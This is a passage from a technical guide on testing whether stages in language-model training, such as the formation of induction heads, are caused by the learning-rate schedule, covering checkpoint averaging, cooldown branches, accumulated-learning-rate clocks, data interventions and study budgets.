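An equal average therefore corresponds to a linear decay, and unequal averages can imitate other decay shapes. The match is approximate because the gradients come from the constant-rate run. In a real decay, smaller steps would have led to different weights and therefore different gradients.

Averaging checkpoints can still closely imitate learning-rate decay. Tian and colleagues trained a model with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active for each token, at a constant learning rate. At five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, they compared the average of four recent checkpoints with a separate decay run of 100 billion tokens. The benchmark scores were similar at all five points. Averaging saved checkpoints takes little compute, so a researcher who has them can use it as a first check before running cooldown branches.

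Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*. They split a run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch for 250 billion more, one at a constant learning rate and the other with a decay. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch did better than the decaying model at first and about as well later.

In another experiment, Tian and colleagues found that averaging gave a higher benchmark score than decaying the learning rate (63.95 against 62.67), but also a slightly higher language-modelling loss (0.697 against 0.675). Whether averaging appears to reproduce a stage could therefore depend on whether the marker is a benchmark or the loss.

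#### Choosing the window

In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested weight averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. They found that averaging the weights from a run with a constant learning rate generally couldn't replace decaying the rate. Averaging during a run with decay did speed up training, and the best averaging window covered about 1% of the run.

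By contrast, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Anytime Pretraining* that one constant-rate run with averaging closely matched separate cosine runs of many lengths. They trained models with 150 and 300 million parameters and let the averaging window grow in proportion to elapsed training time. This may explain some of the disagreement, although the tasks also differed.

The right window therefore depends on the run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints to track a large model's quality without separate decay runs, trying three windows each time and choosing the best. That is reasonable for estimating how good the model is. For dating a stage, however, the window should be fixed in advance, because a change in the best window could create a jump that is mistaken for a stage.

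The benefit of averaging also depends on how much noise remains. *Nemotron 3 Super*, Tian and colleagues, and Ajroldi and colleagues all found that averaging helped little once the learning rate had decayed. In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) found that near the end of a run whose learning rate had fallen to 5% of its peak, an equal average of the last eight checkpoints did slightly worse than the final weights alone. A mixture of 40% average and 60% final weights did slightly better than either.

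They explain this as a trade-off between noise and lag. Averaging cancels noise but also pulls the weights back towards earlier checkpoints. When they stopped the decay at 15% of the peak rate instead of 5%, the final weights got worse by 0.0038 bits per byte, while a partial average improved by 0.0008. Because the effect of a schedule change can depend on which weights are evaluated, two runs with different schedules should be compared using both raw and averaged weights.

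### Averaging across a real transition

If the network is bouncing around one solution, the average lies closer to that solution than most individual checkpoints do. If it is moving to a new solution, the average mixes the old weights with the new ones. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 500 updates, and a weight jumps to a new value just before the checkpoint at update 10,000. In an average of the last ten checkpoints, the weight is halfway to its new value at update 12,000 and reaches it only at 14,500.

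The mixed weights can also perform badly. For example, suppose a skill needs two components of strengths a and b, with a loss of (1 − ab)². Both strengths are 0 before the transition, giving a loss of 1, and both are 1 afterwards, giving a loss of 0. Averaging five checkpoints from before and five from after sets both strengths to 0.5, so their product is 0.25 and the loss is 0.56. This is worse than both the newest checkpoint's loss of 0 and the ten checkpoints' average loss of 0.5.

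Li, Ma and colleagues found that early in training, at 204 billion tokens, averaging checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave worse results than using the latest checkpoint alone. They attribute this to the large changes in the weights at that stage. The spacing mattered less as training continued.

Their mathematical analysis suggests comparing the loss of the averaged weights with the average loss of the checkpoints. If the loss around the checkpoints is a quadratic valley, the first can't exceed the second. If it is higher, as in the two-component example, the checkpoints don't all lie in one such valley, which is evidence that the network did more than bounce around. If the averaged weights only do worse than the newest checkpoint, that is much weaker evidence, since ordinary steady progress can also produce that result.

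Averaging across the onset of a suspected stage would blur it, so a researcher can average separately over a window that ends before the onset and one that begins after it. In the opening example, the first window covers updates 75,000 to 79,000, just before the cooldown. Suppose the individual checkpoints in that window have losses near 3.10, the averaged model has a loss of 3.00, and the loss after the cooldown is 2.95. Removing noise, with no further training, then accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 drop. If a structural marker also appears in the averaged model, the network had already learned the mechanism before the cooldown made it visible.

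If the marker doesn't appear, the result is less informative, because averaging cancels only noise that differs between checkpoints, and noise in directions of low curvature can persist for thousands of updates. Averaging over a wider window would cancel more of this noise but might include weights from before the mechanism formed.

### If a stage survives, or disappears

If a stage appears in a schedule-free run that passes the decay check, the stage doesn't need a planned fall in the learning rate. It could still depend on the warmup, the level of γ or a drift in the effective rate.

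The stage could also depend on low noise. The schedule-free optimizer computes gradients at y, which is less noisy, so a mechanism might form there that a high constant rate would prevent. Averaged checkpoints can help detect this. Suppose three-digit addition appears during the cooldown at update 80,000 in the original run, but at update 30,000 in the schedule-free run. If an average of constant-rate checkpoints from around update 40,000 can also add three-digit numbers, the network probably already had the skill and noise was hiding it. If the average can't, low noise may have helped the skill form, although the change of optimizer could also be responsible.

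A stage may disappear because it needed the decay, but also because the averaging delayed it beyond the end of the run, because β was too low, or because the stage depends on something else about AdamW, such as its first moment estimate. Measuring y, repeating the decay check and training for longer address the delay and the low β.

For the third, a researcher can start two AdamW branches from the same schedule-free checkpoint, using x as the starting weights. Both branches warm up to the same low rate, then one holds that rate while the other decays it to zero. If the marker changes only in the decaying branch, the falling rate triggered, enabled or revealed the stage. If it changes in both, the switch to AdamW or the extra training is the more likely cause.

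## Comparing when a marker appears across runs: tokens, updates or accumulated learning rate

A researcher who has trained the same network under several schedules can compare when a marker appears in each run. The matched-token check tests whether it appears at the same token count in every run, as it should if the structure behind the marker depends on how much data the network has seen. If the structure depends on how far the weights have moved, the marker should appear later in runs whose learning rate was lower up to that point.

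The check works only if the schedules differ enough before the onset. Suppose a marker begins to change at update 20,000 of the constant-rate run described earlier, and each update covers 500,000 tokens. The table shows when the marker would then begin to change under the other schedules.

| Schedule | Onset if tokens set it | Onset if the accumulated rate sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
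| Cosine | 10 billion | 10.3 billion |
| One-cycle | 10 billion | 21.8 billion |

Variation between seeds could easily hide the 3% difference between the constant and cosine runs, but the explanations' predictions for the one-cycle run differ by a factor of two.

A stage can also appear at the same token count in every run because the schedules share a milestone. If every run warms up over the first 1% of the same number of tokens, a stage triggered by the end of warmup will pass the matched-token check. Other experiments set the length of warmup in updates. In *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, Li, Zhang and He (2021) trained GPT-2 models on 157 billion tokens with batches of 512 and 4,096 texts, and used 3,000 warmup updates for both. Warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens with the small batch and 12.6 billion with the large one. A stage triggered by the end of that warmup would appear at the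 same update with both batch sizes, but after about eight times as many tokens with the large batch. The schedules in a matched-token check should therefore have different warmup lengths and different decay times.

### How batch size moves the onset of induction heads

The most systematic measurements of when induction heads appear come from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, which is also the source of the earlier formula for the onset in updates. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English web text, using batches of 4 to 512 texts and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also included six Pythia models.

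For each run, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three connected straight lines to its curve, for the initial plateau, the rise and the final plateau. They defined the onset as the point where the first line meets the second. Other researchers have used the steepest point of the curve or the first point above a threshold.

These rules can give different answers about whether an onset moved. Suppose the score starts to rise from 0.02 at 45 million tokens in two runs, but rises twice as fast in one of them. A threshold of 0.22 puts the onset at 55 million tokens in the fast run and 65 million in the slow one, while the first knot is at 45 million in both. Aoyama and colleagues call a change in the starting point "shifting" and a change in steepness "slanting".

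In tokens, their formula for the onset is

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the context length. The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of .986, which makes the fit look better than it is. Both counts include the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula said little about the number of updates. A harder test is to predict the updates for models left out of the fit. There the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

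The fit rules out an onset at either a fixed number of updates or a fixed number of tokens. When the formula gives the onset in updates, the exponents for batch size and context length would both be 0 if the number of updates were fixed, and −1 if the number of tokens were fixed. The 95% intervals are −0.45 to −0.29 for batch size and −0.76 to −0.47 for context length.

For a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an onset at about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) with 16 texts per batch, and at about 780 updates (407 million tokens) with 512. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each, three of them at this context length. The measured values below are means over the seeds, converted from what appear to be base-10 logarithms.

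| Texts per batch | Updates, formula | Updates, measured | Tokens, formula | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million | 127 million |
| 512 | 780 | 810 | 407 million | 426 million |

With a batch 32 times larger, the onset came after a quarter as many updates but eight times as many tokens. The standard deviation between seeds was 5–8%, so chance can't explain these differences.

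The measured onsets also depart from the formula at large batch sizes. The formula predicts that going from 128 to 512 texts per batch will reduce the number of updates before onset by 40%, but the number fell by only 16%. The onset seems to approach a fixed number of updates as batches grow. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the gradient is already accurate enough at those sizes, so a larger batch adds little.

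#### The learning rate in these runs

Aoyama and colleagues trained every model with the same peak learning rate of 0.0005, a warmup over the first 1% of the run, and a cosine decay over the rest. But a run of 1 billion tokens has far fewer updates when the batches are large, so each batch size had a different schedule. The figures below use the measured onsets and assume that the rate decayed to zero.

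| Texts per batch | Length of warmup | Onset, as share of run | Rate at onset | Accumulated rate at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 610 updates | 5% | 0.00050 | 1.45 |
| 128 | 76 | 13% | 0.00048 | 0.46 |
| 512 | 19 | 43% | 0.00031 | 0.35 |

With the largest batch, warmup lasted only 19 updates, and the learning rate had fallen by more than a third before the heads began to form. Either could have changed the onset, so the exponent of 0.63 doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of the schedule. To separate them, an experiment could give every run the same number of warmup updates, then hold the rate constant until well after the onset. The accumulated learning rate at onset differs by a factor of four across runs, so it doesn't line up the onsets either.

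#### Repeated pairs of tokens

A token count is also only a rough measure of the data that matters. Induction heads are useful when a pair of adjacent tokens appears twice in the same context, so when they form might depend on how many repeated pairs the model has seen. Aoyama and colleagues tested this by selecting chunks of natural text so that a set share contained a repeated pair, while keeping batch size and context length fixed.

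More repetition made the score rise more steeply (correlation 0.93) but didn't significantly change the onset (−0.64, p = 0.12). A model with repeated pairs in only 30% of its chunks never formed induction heads. If the onset required a fixed number of repeated pairs, doubling their share should have halved the training needed to reach it. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because the correlation points in the expected direction and comes from few models.

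The effect of context length is just as hard to interpret. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the onset generally came after fewer updates when contexts were longer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found the opposite in a minimal artificial task, where the time to onset grew with the square of the context length. In natural text, a longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but also gives the head more positions to search. The net effect may depend on the task, so a comparison of schedules should keep the context length fixed.

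### When accumulated learning rate is a good clock

The accumulated learning rate is the sum of the rates of all updates so far. It works as a measure of training time because ten small steps in roughly the same direction move the weights about as far as one step ten times as large. Qu and Liu relied on this when they stopped their fixed-rate runs at the same accumulated rate.

The approximation holds while the learning rate is small compared with the inverse of the curvature. For example, plain gradient descent on a single weight with a curvature of 1 can reach an accumulated learning rate of 2 in different ways. After 200 updates at a rate of 0.01, 13.4% of the weight's initial distance to the minimum is left. After 20 updates at 0.1, a similar 12.2% is left. But after four updates at 0.5, only 6.3% is left, and a single update at 2 moves the weight to the other side of the minimum, as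 far away as it started.

In the limit of very small steps, the weights follow a smooth path called the gradient flow, on which time is the accumulated learning rate. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), gradient descent stays close to this path while training is stable and leaves it once the largest curvature reaches the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models the next phase, in which the weights bounce from side to side and the bouncing steers them towards flatter regions. A higher learning rate lowers the limit, so two runs at different rates should match at equal accumulated learning rate only until the run with the higher rate reaches its limit.

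#### Loss on this clock

Even when training is stable, the loss is a poor marker to compare at equal accumulated learning rates because it also includes noise from recent updates. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* approximates this noise for a regression model trained with SGD. In this approximation, each update adds noise proportional to the square of its learning rate, and that noise fades as the accumulated rate grows. Two runs with the same accumulated rate can therefore have different losses if one had a high rate more recently.

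*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* compared runs that stopped at the same accumulated learning rate, using a 30-million-parameter language model and plain SGD. All eleven runs continued from one checkpoint, which had been trained at a constant rate. The rate stayed constant in one run and fell at a different speed in each of the others. Faster decay gave a lower loss, though the gains shrank as the decay got steeper.

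Noise may not be the whole reason. The formula for these schedules implies that the run without decay needed about 14,000 more updates to reach the stopping point, while the run with the fastest decay needed about 1.15 million and so saw about 80 times as much data. The experiment also used only one seed.

The same paper reports that the loss curves of runs with different batch sizes do match when plotted against accumulated learning rate, if the ratio of batch size to learning rate changes in the same way during both runs. With plain SGD, for example, 1,000 updates at a rate of 0.1 with 64 texts per batch should give about the same loss as 2,000 updates at 0.05 with 32 texts. Both runs accumulate a rate of 100 and see 64,000 texts, so runs can reach the same loss at the same token count and accumulated rate but after different numbers of updates. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the curves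 matched when the ratio of batch size to the square of the learning rate was the same.

#### Adam

Adam also changes how batch size and learning rate trade off. It divides each step by the square root of its second moment estimate. When gradients are mostly noise, that square root is about the size of the noise, which is proportional to 1/√B for batch size B. A batch four times as large halves the noise, so at the same learning rate the weights move about twice as far per update in the useful direction.

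Multiplying the accumulated learning rate by √B allows for this. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the result at the onset is 5.8 for 16 texts per batch, 5.2 for 128 and 7.9 for 512. The largest value is 1.5 times the smallest, whereas the uncorrected rates differ by a factor of four. The value at 512 may be higher because noise no longer dominates the gradient in such a large batch. Three configurations are too few to establish a new measure of training progress, but the calculation suggests that much of the batch-size effect comes from how Adam scales its steps.

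*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a related result for very noisy gradients. In its continuous approximation of training, an SGD step counts as η units of time, but an Adam step counts as η². The η is squared because the paper compares runs whose batch size grows with the square of the learning rate, so runs with higher rates have less gradient noise. If the batch size stays fixed, the useful part of Adam's step remains roughly proportional to η, and the plain sum of learning rates is a reasonable first choice.

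Comparing runs by accumulated learning rate stops being reasonable when Adam's second moment estimate is out of date, because a weight can then move slowly while the accumulated rate keeps growing as usual.

#### Warmup, instability and model size

A warmup can matter far more than its share of the accumulated rate suggests, as it did in Qu and Liu's runs.

Accumulated learning rate can be useless for comparing runs when training is unstable. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) studies how well small models with a modified attention layer learn to copy repeated patterns. At one strong setting of the modification, the usual constant rate made the layer's gain grow out of control, and the training loss fell only from 9.04 to 9.01 over 3,000 updates. Dividing the rate by nine let induction heads form in two of three seeds, at updates 1,350 and 1,750. By then, those runs had accumulated only as much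 learning rate as 150 and 194 updates at the original rate.

Accumulated rates also aren't comparable between models of different widths. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts an onset at about update 390 for every Pythia model, while the learning rate is still warming up. By that point, the 70-million-parameter model has accumulated a rate of about 0.053 and the 6.9-billion-parameter model only 0.0064. If the formula holds for both models, their accumulated rates at onset differ by a factor of about eight. The larger model is eight times as wide, so multiplying the accumulated rate by the width would remove almost all the difference. This fits the rule that the best Adam rate is inversely proportional to width.

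#### The regression stages on a different clock

Within one run, switching from updates to accumulated learning rate as the measure of training time makes some stages a larger share of the run and others a smaller share. Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression model on a one-cycle schedule, and the figures below again assume PyTorch's defaults for the initial and final learning rates.

| Stage | Share of updates | Share of accumulated rate |
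|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | 39% | 61% |
| 5 | 36% | 25% |

The local learning coefficient (LLC) fell in the third and fourth stages. Per 1,000 updates, it fell by 0.14 in the third stage and 0.23 in the fourth, so the fall seems to speed up. Per unit of accumulated learning rate, it fell by 0.13 and then 0.10, so the fall slows down. The higher learning rate may be enough to explain why the LLC fell faster per update in the fourth stage, but not why it fell at all.

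### Measuring a difference in onset

Runs that compare schedules should share their batch size, context length and order of data. Each update then covers the same tokens in every run, so counting updates or tokens gives the same comparison, and the useful contrast is between either count and the accumulated learning rate. All three are still worth reporting, because other researchers may want to compare the result with runs at a different batch size.

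Before training, the researcher fixes the marker, the onset rule, the axis for the fit and the smallest difference that would matter. A rise that is straight when plotted against tokens is curved when plotted against their logarithm, so the choice of axis moves the knot.

The choice of marker can change the conclusion about whether timing follows tokens, updates or accumulated learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how accurately their models completed repeated sequences. Accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, and its onset depended more on batch size. With onset measured in updates, the batch-size exponent was −0.59 for accuracy and −0.37 for the prefix-matching score. A threshold rule must also allow for chance. They estimated that, with a context of only four tokens, a score has to reach 0.72 to be clearly above what random attention would produce.

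Each seed then gets one run per schedule, with the same initial weights and batches. Here are invented onsets, in updates, for five seeds under the constant and one-cycle schedules from the start of this section.

| Seed | Constant | One-cycle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,400 | 42,800 | 23,400 |
| 2 | 20,100 | 44,300 | 24,200 |
| 3 | 21,000 | 44,600 | 23,600 |
| 4 | 20,600 | 44,100 | 23,500 |
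| 5 | 18,900 | 43,200 | 24,300 |

The researcher converts each onset to the other clocks, takes the difference within each pair and computes a 95% interval for the mean difference.

| Clock | Mean, constant | Mean, one-cycle | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 20,000 | 43,800 | 23,300 to 24,300 |
| Tokens | 10.0 billion | 21.9 billion | 11.6 to 12.2 billion |
| Accumulated rate | 19.0 | 19.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

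The onset fails the matched-token check by a wide margin. When the onset is measured in accumulated learning rate, the interval for the difference between runs includes zero and extends to less than 4% of the onset, so any remaining difference is small. An interval of −10 to 10 would also include zero but would show almost nothing, so the researcher needs to decide in advance how large a difference matters.

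Pairing the seeds makes the comparison more precise. In this example, treating the ten runs as unrelated would widen the margin from about 500 updates to about 1,200. Pairing helps less if seeds that start early under one schedule don't tend to start early under the other.

#### Sparse checkpoints

The gap between checkpoints largely limits how precisely we can date an onset. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per run, spaced 10 million tokens apart between 10 and 100 million, and 100 million apart after that. They measured onsets at 53 and 426 million tokens, where the gaps are 19% and 23% of the onset. The standard deviation between seeds is smaller than either gap, so it may understate the uncertainty. Gaps of this size hardly matter when two onsets differ by a factor of eight, but they could hide a 10% shift caused by the schedule.

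Fitting straight lines can locate the start of a rise between checkpoints, but only if at least two checkpoints fall within the rise. Suppose the score is flat at 0.02 until 45 million tokens, climbs steadily to 0.42 at 65 million, and then stays there. Checkpoints every 10 million tokens give scores of 0.12 at 50 million and 0.32 at 60 million, and the line through them meets the initial plateau at exactly 45 million. With checkpoints every 20 million tokens, only the one at 60 million falls within the rise. Any starting point between 40 million and just under 60 million then fits the data perfectly, so the software's choice among them is arbitrary.

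The simplest remedy is to compute the marker during training instead of saving the weights. A prefix-matching score needs only a few dozen short random sequences, so a researcher can measure it every 200 updates when the onset is near update 20,000. If the marker takes too long to compute that often, the researcher can locate the rise using widely spaced checkpoints, then restart from the last full snapshot before it and save checkpoints more often.

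Public checkpoints often start too late to show when a marker appears. Aoyama and colleagues left out the OLMo models because the earliest available checkpoint was saved after 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads had probably formed. A high score at that checkpoint shows only that the onset came before 4 billion tokens, so two OLMo models with high scores could have had very different onsets.

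A run can also end before the marker appears. In *Phase Space Attention*, the third seed at the reduced learning rate hadn't formed induction heads by update 6,000, but its loss on repeated patterns was still falling. Its onset should be recorded as "later than 6,000". Leaving the seed out would give a mean onset of 1,550 updates, which is too early, and entering it as 6,000 would treat the end of the run as an onset. The median onset of the three seeds is 1,750 updates, however late the third one is.

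## Combining the controls and changing the data or architecture instead

The controls so far change the learning rate or the optimizer but not the task. If a stage still appears under these controls, it doesn't need the original schedule, but its cause is still unknown. The other half of the test keeps the schedule fixed and changes the data or architecture. If a new mechanism causes the stage, making that mechanism easier or harder to learn should move the stage or remove it. The stage should stay where it was if the schedule alone produces it.

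*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a general design for such tests called the forked run, in which copies of one checkpoint continue training with a single factor changed. A cooldown branch is a forked run that changes the learning rate. Forked runs can also change the data, and researchers can compare architectures in a similar way by training each from the start.

### Letting induction form in one layer

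Before they intervened, Olsson and colleagues had some evidence that the schedule did not cause induction heads to form. The heads formed in a window that matched no planned change in the learning rate, warmup or weight decay. Nearly all their models saw the same tokens in the same order, so a particular stretch of text could still have been responsible. However, some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition.

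They then made induction easier. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. To find B after a second A, the key at B's position has to carry information about the A before it, which normally takes an extra layer. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 and mixed neighbouring keys:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

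At s = 0.3, the key at B's position is 70% A's key, so a single layer can find the match. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never acquired, and deeper models developed it earlier. If the modified models kept the original learning-rate schedule, the schedule can't explain either change.

Olsson and colleagues also reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major causes of in-context learning, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time. They caution that other mechanisms may contribute in large models, where the modification made less difference.

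### Masking and duplicating training samples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed the data instead. They retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, keeping the official hyperparameters, data order and random seeds.

The end of warmup is a poor general explanation for when induction heads form in the Pythia models. Warmup ends at update 1,430, but the windows that Chen, Luo and Pan identified for the three larger models close by updates 1,200, 1,000 and 800, while the learning rate is still rising. In the smallest model, induction heads formed between updates 1,000 and 2,000, so an overlay of that model alone would give reason to suspect the schedule.

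To find the texts that mattered, they estimated how much each training text z influenced a head's ability f to copy repeated tokens:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

L(z) is the loss on the text, H describes the curvature of the training loss, and all derivatives are taken only with respect to the head's own weights. A positive score means slightly upweighting the text in training should strengthen the head. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 texts in the window and selected the top 100,000. Many were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and near-gibberish strings.

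Ignoring the gradients from the selected texts delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random texts had little effect. The random comparison also controls for the extra updates that inserted texts add to the schedule. With the batch size used in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), 1,024 texts per update, inserting 100,000 texts adds about 98 updates, whether the texts are selected or random.

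All the runs eventually reached similar scores, so the selected texts affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. In updates 1,400 to 1,500, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential texts with equally influential ones from earlier or later in training. These worked about as well, so the timing did not depend on special texts arriving at the right moment. The score still rose when they masked 95% of the texts, leaving about 51 per update. They conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation, which repetitive text speeds up.

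Repeated token pairs explain only part of this. Texts that matched the selected ones in repeated pairs and triples, domain and entropy had a smaller effect. This fits the earlier finding that more repeated pairs made the rise steeper but didn't clearly change when it began.

Removing data can also have unintended effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study in which deleting some personal information made a model memorise more of what remained. An experiment that changes the data therefore needs a measure of an unrelated ability as well as a random control. When Chen, Luo and Pan added influential texts, general language loss and factual recall stayed close to the baseline.

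These experiments show that the timing depends on the data under Pythia's schedule. Nobody varied both the data and the schedule, so the timing may also depend on the schedule.

### Removing the difference in difficulty

A data change can also remove a stage. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. Each sequence had its own random rules, so the model had to infer them from the context.

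The models first predicted all tokens with equal probability. They then learned to count how often each token had appeared, and stayed near that solution for a long time before learning to count which tokens had followed the current one. To test whether the simpler solution caused the delay, Edelman and colleagues changed the training sequences so that every token was equally common, which made counting single tokens useless. The models learned much faster and skipped the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

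The learning rate could still affect such a plateau. In the simplified mathematical model, a small learning rate can keep the network near the token-counting solution for longer.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Structure*, analyse a one-layer transformer that learns an easy feature, which a linear rule can classify, and a hard one, which a linear rule can't. At a high learning rate, the network learns the easy feature while its loss on the hard one stays near log 2, the loss from random guessing. After the rate falls, it learns the hard feature too. Gong and colleagues predict that if both features were equally easy, the network would learn them together, without separate stages, even with the same fall in the rate. On this view, the stages come from the difference in difficulty, and the falling rate makes them easy to see.

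The paper makes this prediction in a remark and doesn't support it with a theorem or experiment. Its synthetic experiment used unequal features and also cut the learning rate from 1.5 to 0.015 at epoch 20 of 400, so it can't separate the two causes. Three more runs would complete the comparison.

| Features | Rate cut at epoch 20 | Rate never cut |
|---|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | Two stages (observed) | Two stages, perhaps less distinct (predicted) |
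| Both easy | No separate stages (predicted) | No separate stages (predicted) |

The top right cell is the least certain, because the theorems show that the network fails to learn the hard feature during a first phase of limited length but don't cover what would happen if the high rate continued.

### A full study

Suppose a marker starts to change at 4 billion tokens in a 10-billion-token cosine run. Each update covers 500,000 tokens, the peak learning rate is 0.001, and warmup lasts 0.2 billion tokens. Running the full set of schedule controls with three seeds takes about 109 billion tokens.

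| Runs | Tokens per seed | Tokens for three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original cosine schedule | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Constant peak rate after the same warmup | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Cooldown branches at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 billion, each 20% as long as the training before it | 4.4 billion | 13.2 billion |
| Two 1-billion-token continuations from 3.5 billion, one with Adam's estimates reset | 2 billion | 6 billion |
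| Schedule-free optimizer | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Total | 36.4 billion | 109.2 billion |

The cooldown branches start from the constant-rate runs, and the reset pairs start from the cosine runs. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues used 1,030 GPU-hours to train their 160-million-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens. At that speed, the full study would take about 375 GPU-hours. For their 1.4-billion-parameter model, it would take about 2,600 GPU-hours.

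The design's one weak point is that the cosine and constant runs have accumulated similar learning rates by 4 billion tokens, because the cosine rate is still 67% of its peak. If the number of tokens determines the onset, it should come at 4 billion in both runs. If the accumulated learning rate determines it, the onset should come at about 3.56 billion in the constant run, only 0.44 billion earlier.

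Three seeds may not be enough to tell these apart. Suppose the onsets are 3.80, 4.00 and 4.20 billion in the cosine runs and 3.50, 3.45 and 3.95 billion in the matching constant runs. The 95% interval for the mean difference is −0.03 to 0.77 billion, which includes both 0 and 0.44. An extra constant run at half the peak rate would be far more informative, because the predicted onsets are 4 billion and 7 billion.

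The data half of the test needs extra compute. One version forks each cosine run at 3 billion tokens and trains two copies to 5 billion, masking influential texts in one copy and random texts in the other. Three seeds require 12 billion tokens of extra training, or about 41 GPU-hours for the 160-million-parameter model. Finding the influential texts could take longer than the training, since Chen, Luo and Pan used 47 GPU-hours to find them for a model of that size.

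### What to run first on a small budget

The schedule overlay and averages of any existing checkpoints come first because they need no training. One constant-rate run with frequent full snapshots comes next. Its result determines which control is most useful after that, and any cooldown branches can start from its snapshots.

If the marker changes in the constant-rate run, the stage doesn't require the decay, and the half-rate run and a data intervention are a better use of the next tokens than cooldowns. If the marker stays flat, cooldown branches from 3 and 5 billion tokens show whether the cooldown's effect depends on earlier training. The two branches use only 1.6 billion tokens together, which brings the total with the constant-rate run to 11.6 billion, about a tenth of the full study.

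How early to run the reset test depends on Adam's β₂. At 0.95, old second moment estimates are almost gone after 45 million tokens, so they are unlikely to explain a stage that lasts for hundreds of millions of tokens. At 0.999, they take 2.3 billion tokens to fade that much, so the test should come early.

Schedule-free runs can wait because each takes as much compute as another constant-rate run and changes the optimizer as well as the schedule. Averaged checkpoints also provide some of the same evidence. A second seed for the constant-rate run is usually a better use of 10 billion tokens.

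### Reading the results together

Each row below lists the expected results for one possible relation between the stage and the schedule. The fourth column gives the expected result of changing the data or architecture so that the suspected mechanism forms sooner, while keeping the original schedule.

| Constant-rate run | Averaged constant-rate checkpoints | Cooldown branches | Mechanism made easier | Relation |
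|---|---|---|---|---|
| No onset | No onset | Onset in every cooldown, however early | Onset stays put | Triggered |
| No onset | No onset | Onset only once the other conditions hold | Earlier only if the rate already allowed it | Enabled |
| Onset at a different token count | Onset | Timing follows the accumulated rate | Onset moves earlier | Shifted |
| No visible onset | Onset | Onset in every cooldown after the learning | Earlier only if noise wasn't hiding it | Revealed |
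| Onset at the same token count | Onset | Onset at the same token count | Onset moves earlier | Independent |

Schedule-free runs are most useful when the table indicates an enabled stage, because they can suggest whether low noise is enough for the stage to appear without a planned decay.

The reset test has no column because it concerns Adam's state rather than the schedule. If resetting the estimates shifts the onset relative to the matching run that kept them, the researcher should investigate the shift before choosing a row. Each marker needs its own row because two markers of the same stage can give different results.

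### A mechanism that forms early and a skill that shows late

In this invented result, the prefix-matching score starts to rise at 4.0 billion tokens in the cosine runs and at 3.6 billion in the constant-rate runs. Accuracy on repeated sequences reaches 70% by the end of the cosine runs but never passes 30% in the constant-rate runs. Cooldowns that start at 2 and 3 billion tokens change neither the score nor the accuracy. Cooldowns that start at 5 and 8 billion raise accuracy to about 68% but barely affect the score.

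The induction heads form without a decay, so their formation is either shifted or independent, and the half-rate run can show which. Most of the later accuracy gain is revealed, because averaging constant-rate checkpoints from around 5 billion tokens raises accuracy to 60% with no further training. This accounts for 30 of the 38 percentage points the cooldown adds. The other 8 could come from remaining noise or learning during the cooldown.

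### A stage that needs a precondition and a lower rate

As in the earlier example of an enabled stage, suppose induction heads need both a previous-token head and a low enough learning rate. In this example, the previous-token head forms at 3.7 billion tokens, and the learning rate must be at most 0.00067. The cooldowns are linear.

| Run | Previous-token head in place | Rate reaches 0.00067 | Onset |
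|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.7 billion | 4.0 billion | 4.0 billion |
| Constant | 3.7 billion | Never | None |
| Branch from 2 billion | Not before the branch ends | 2.13 billion | None |
| Branch from 3 billion | Not before the branch ends | 3.20 billion | None |
| Branch from 4 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.26 billion | 4.26 billion |
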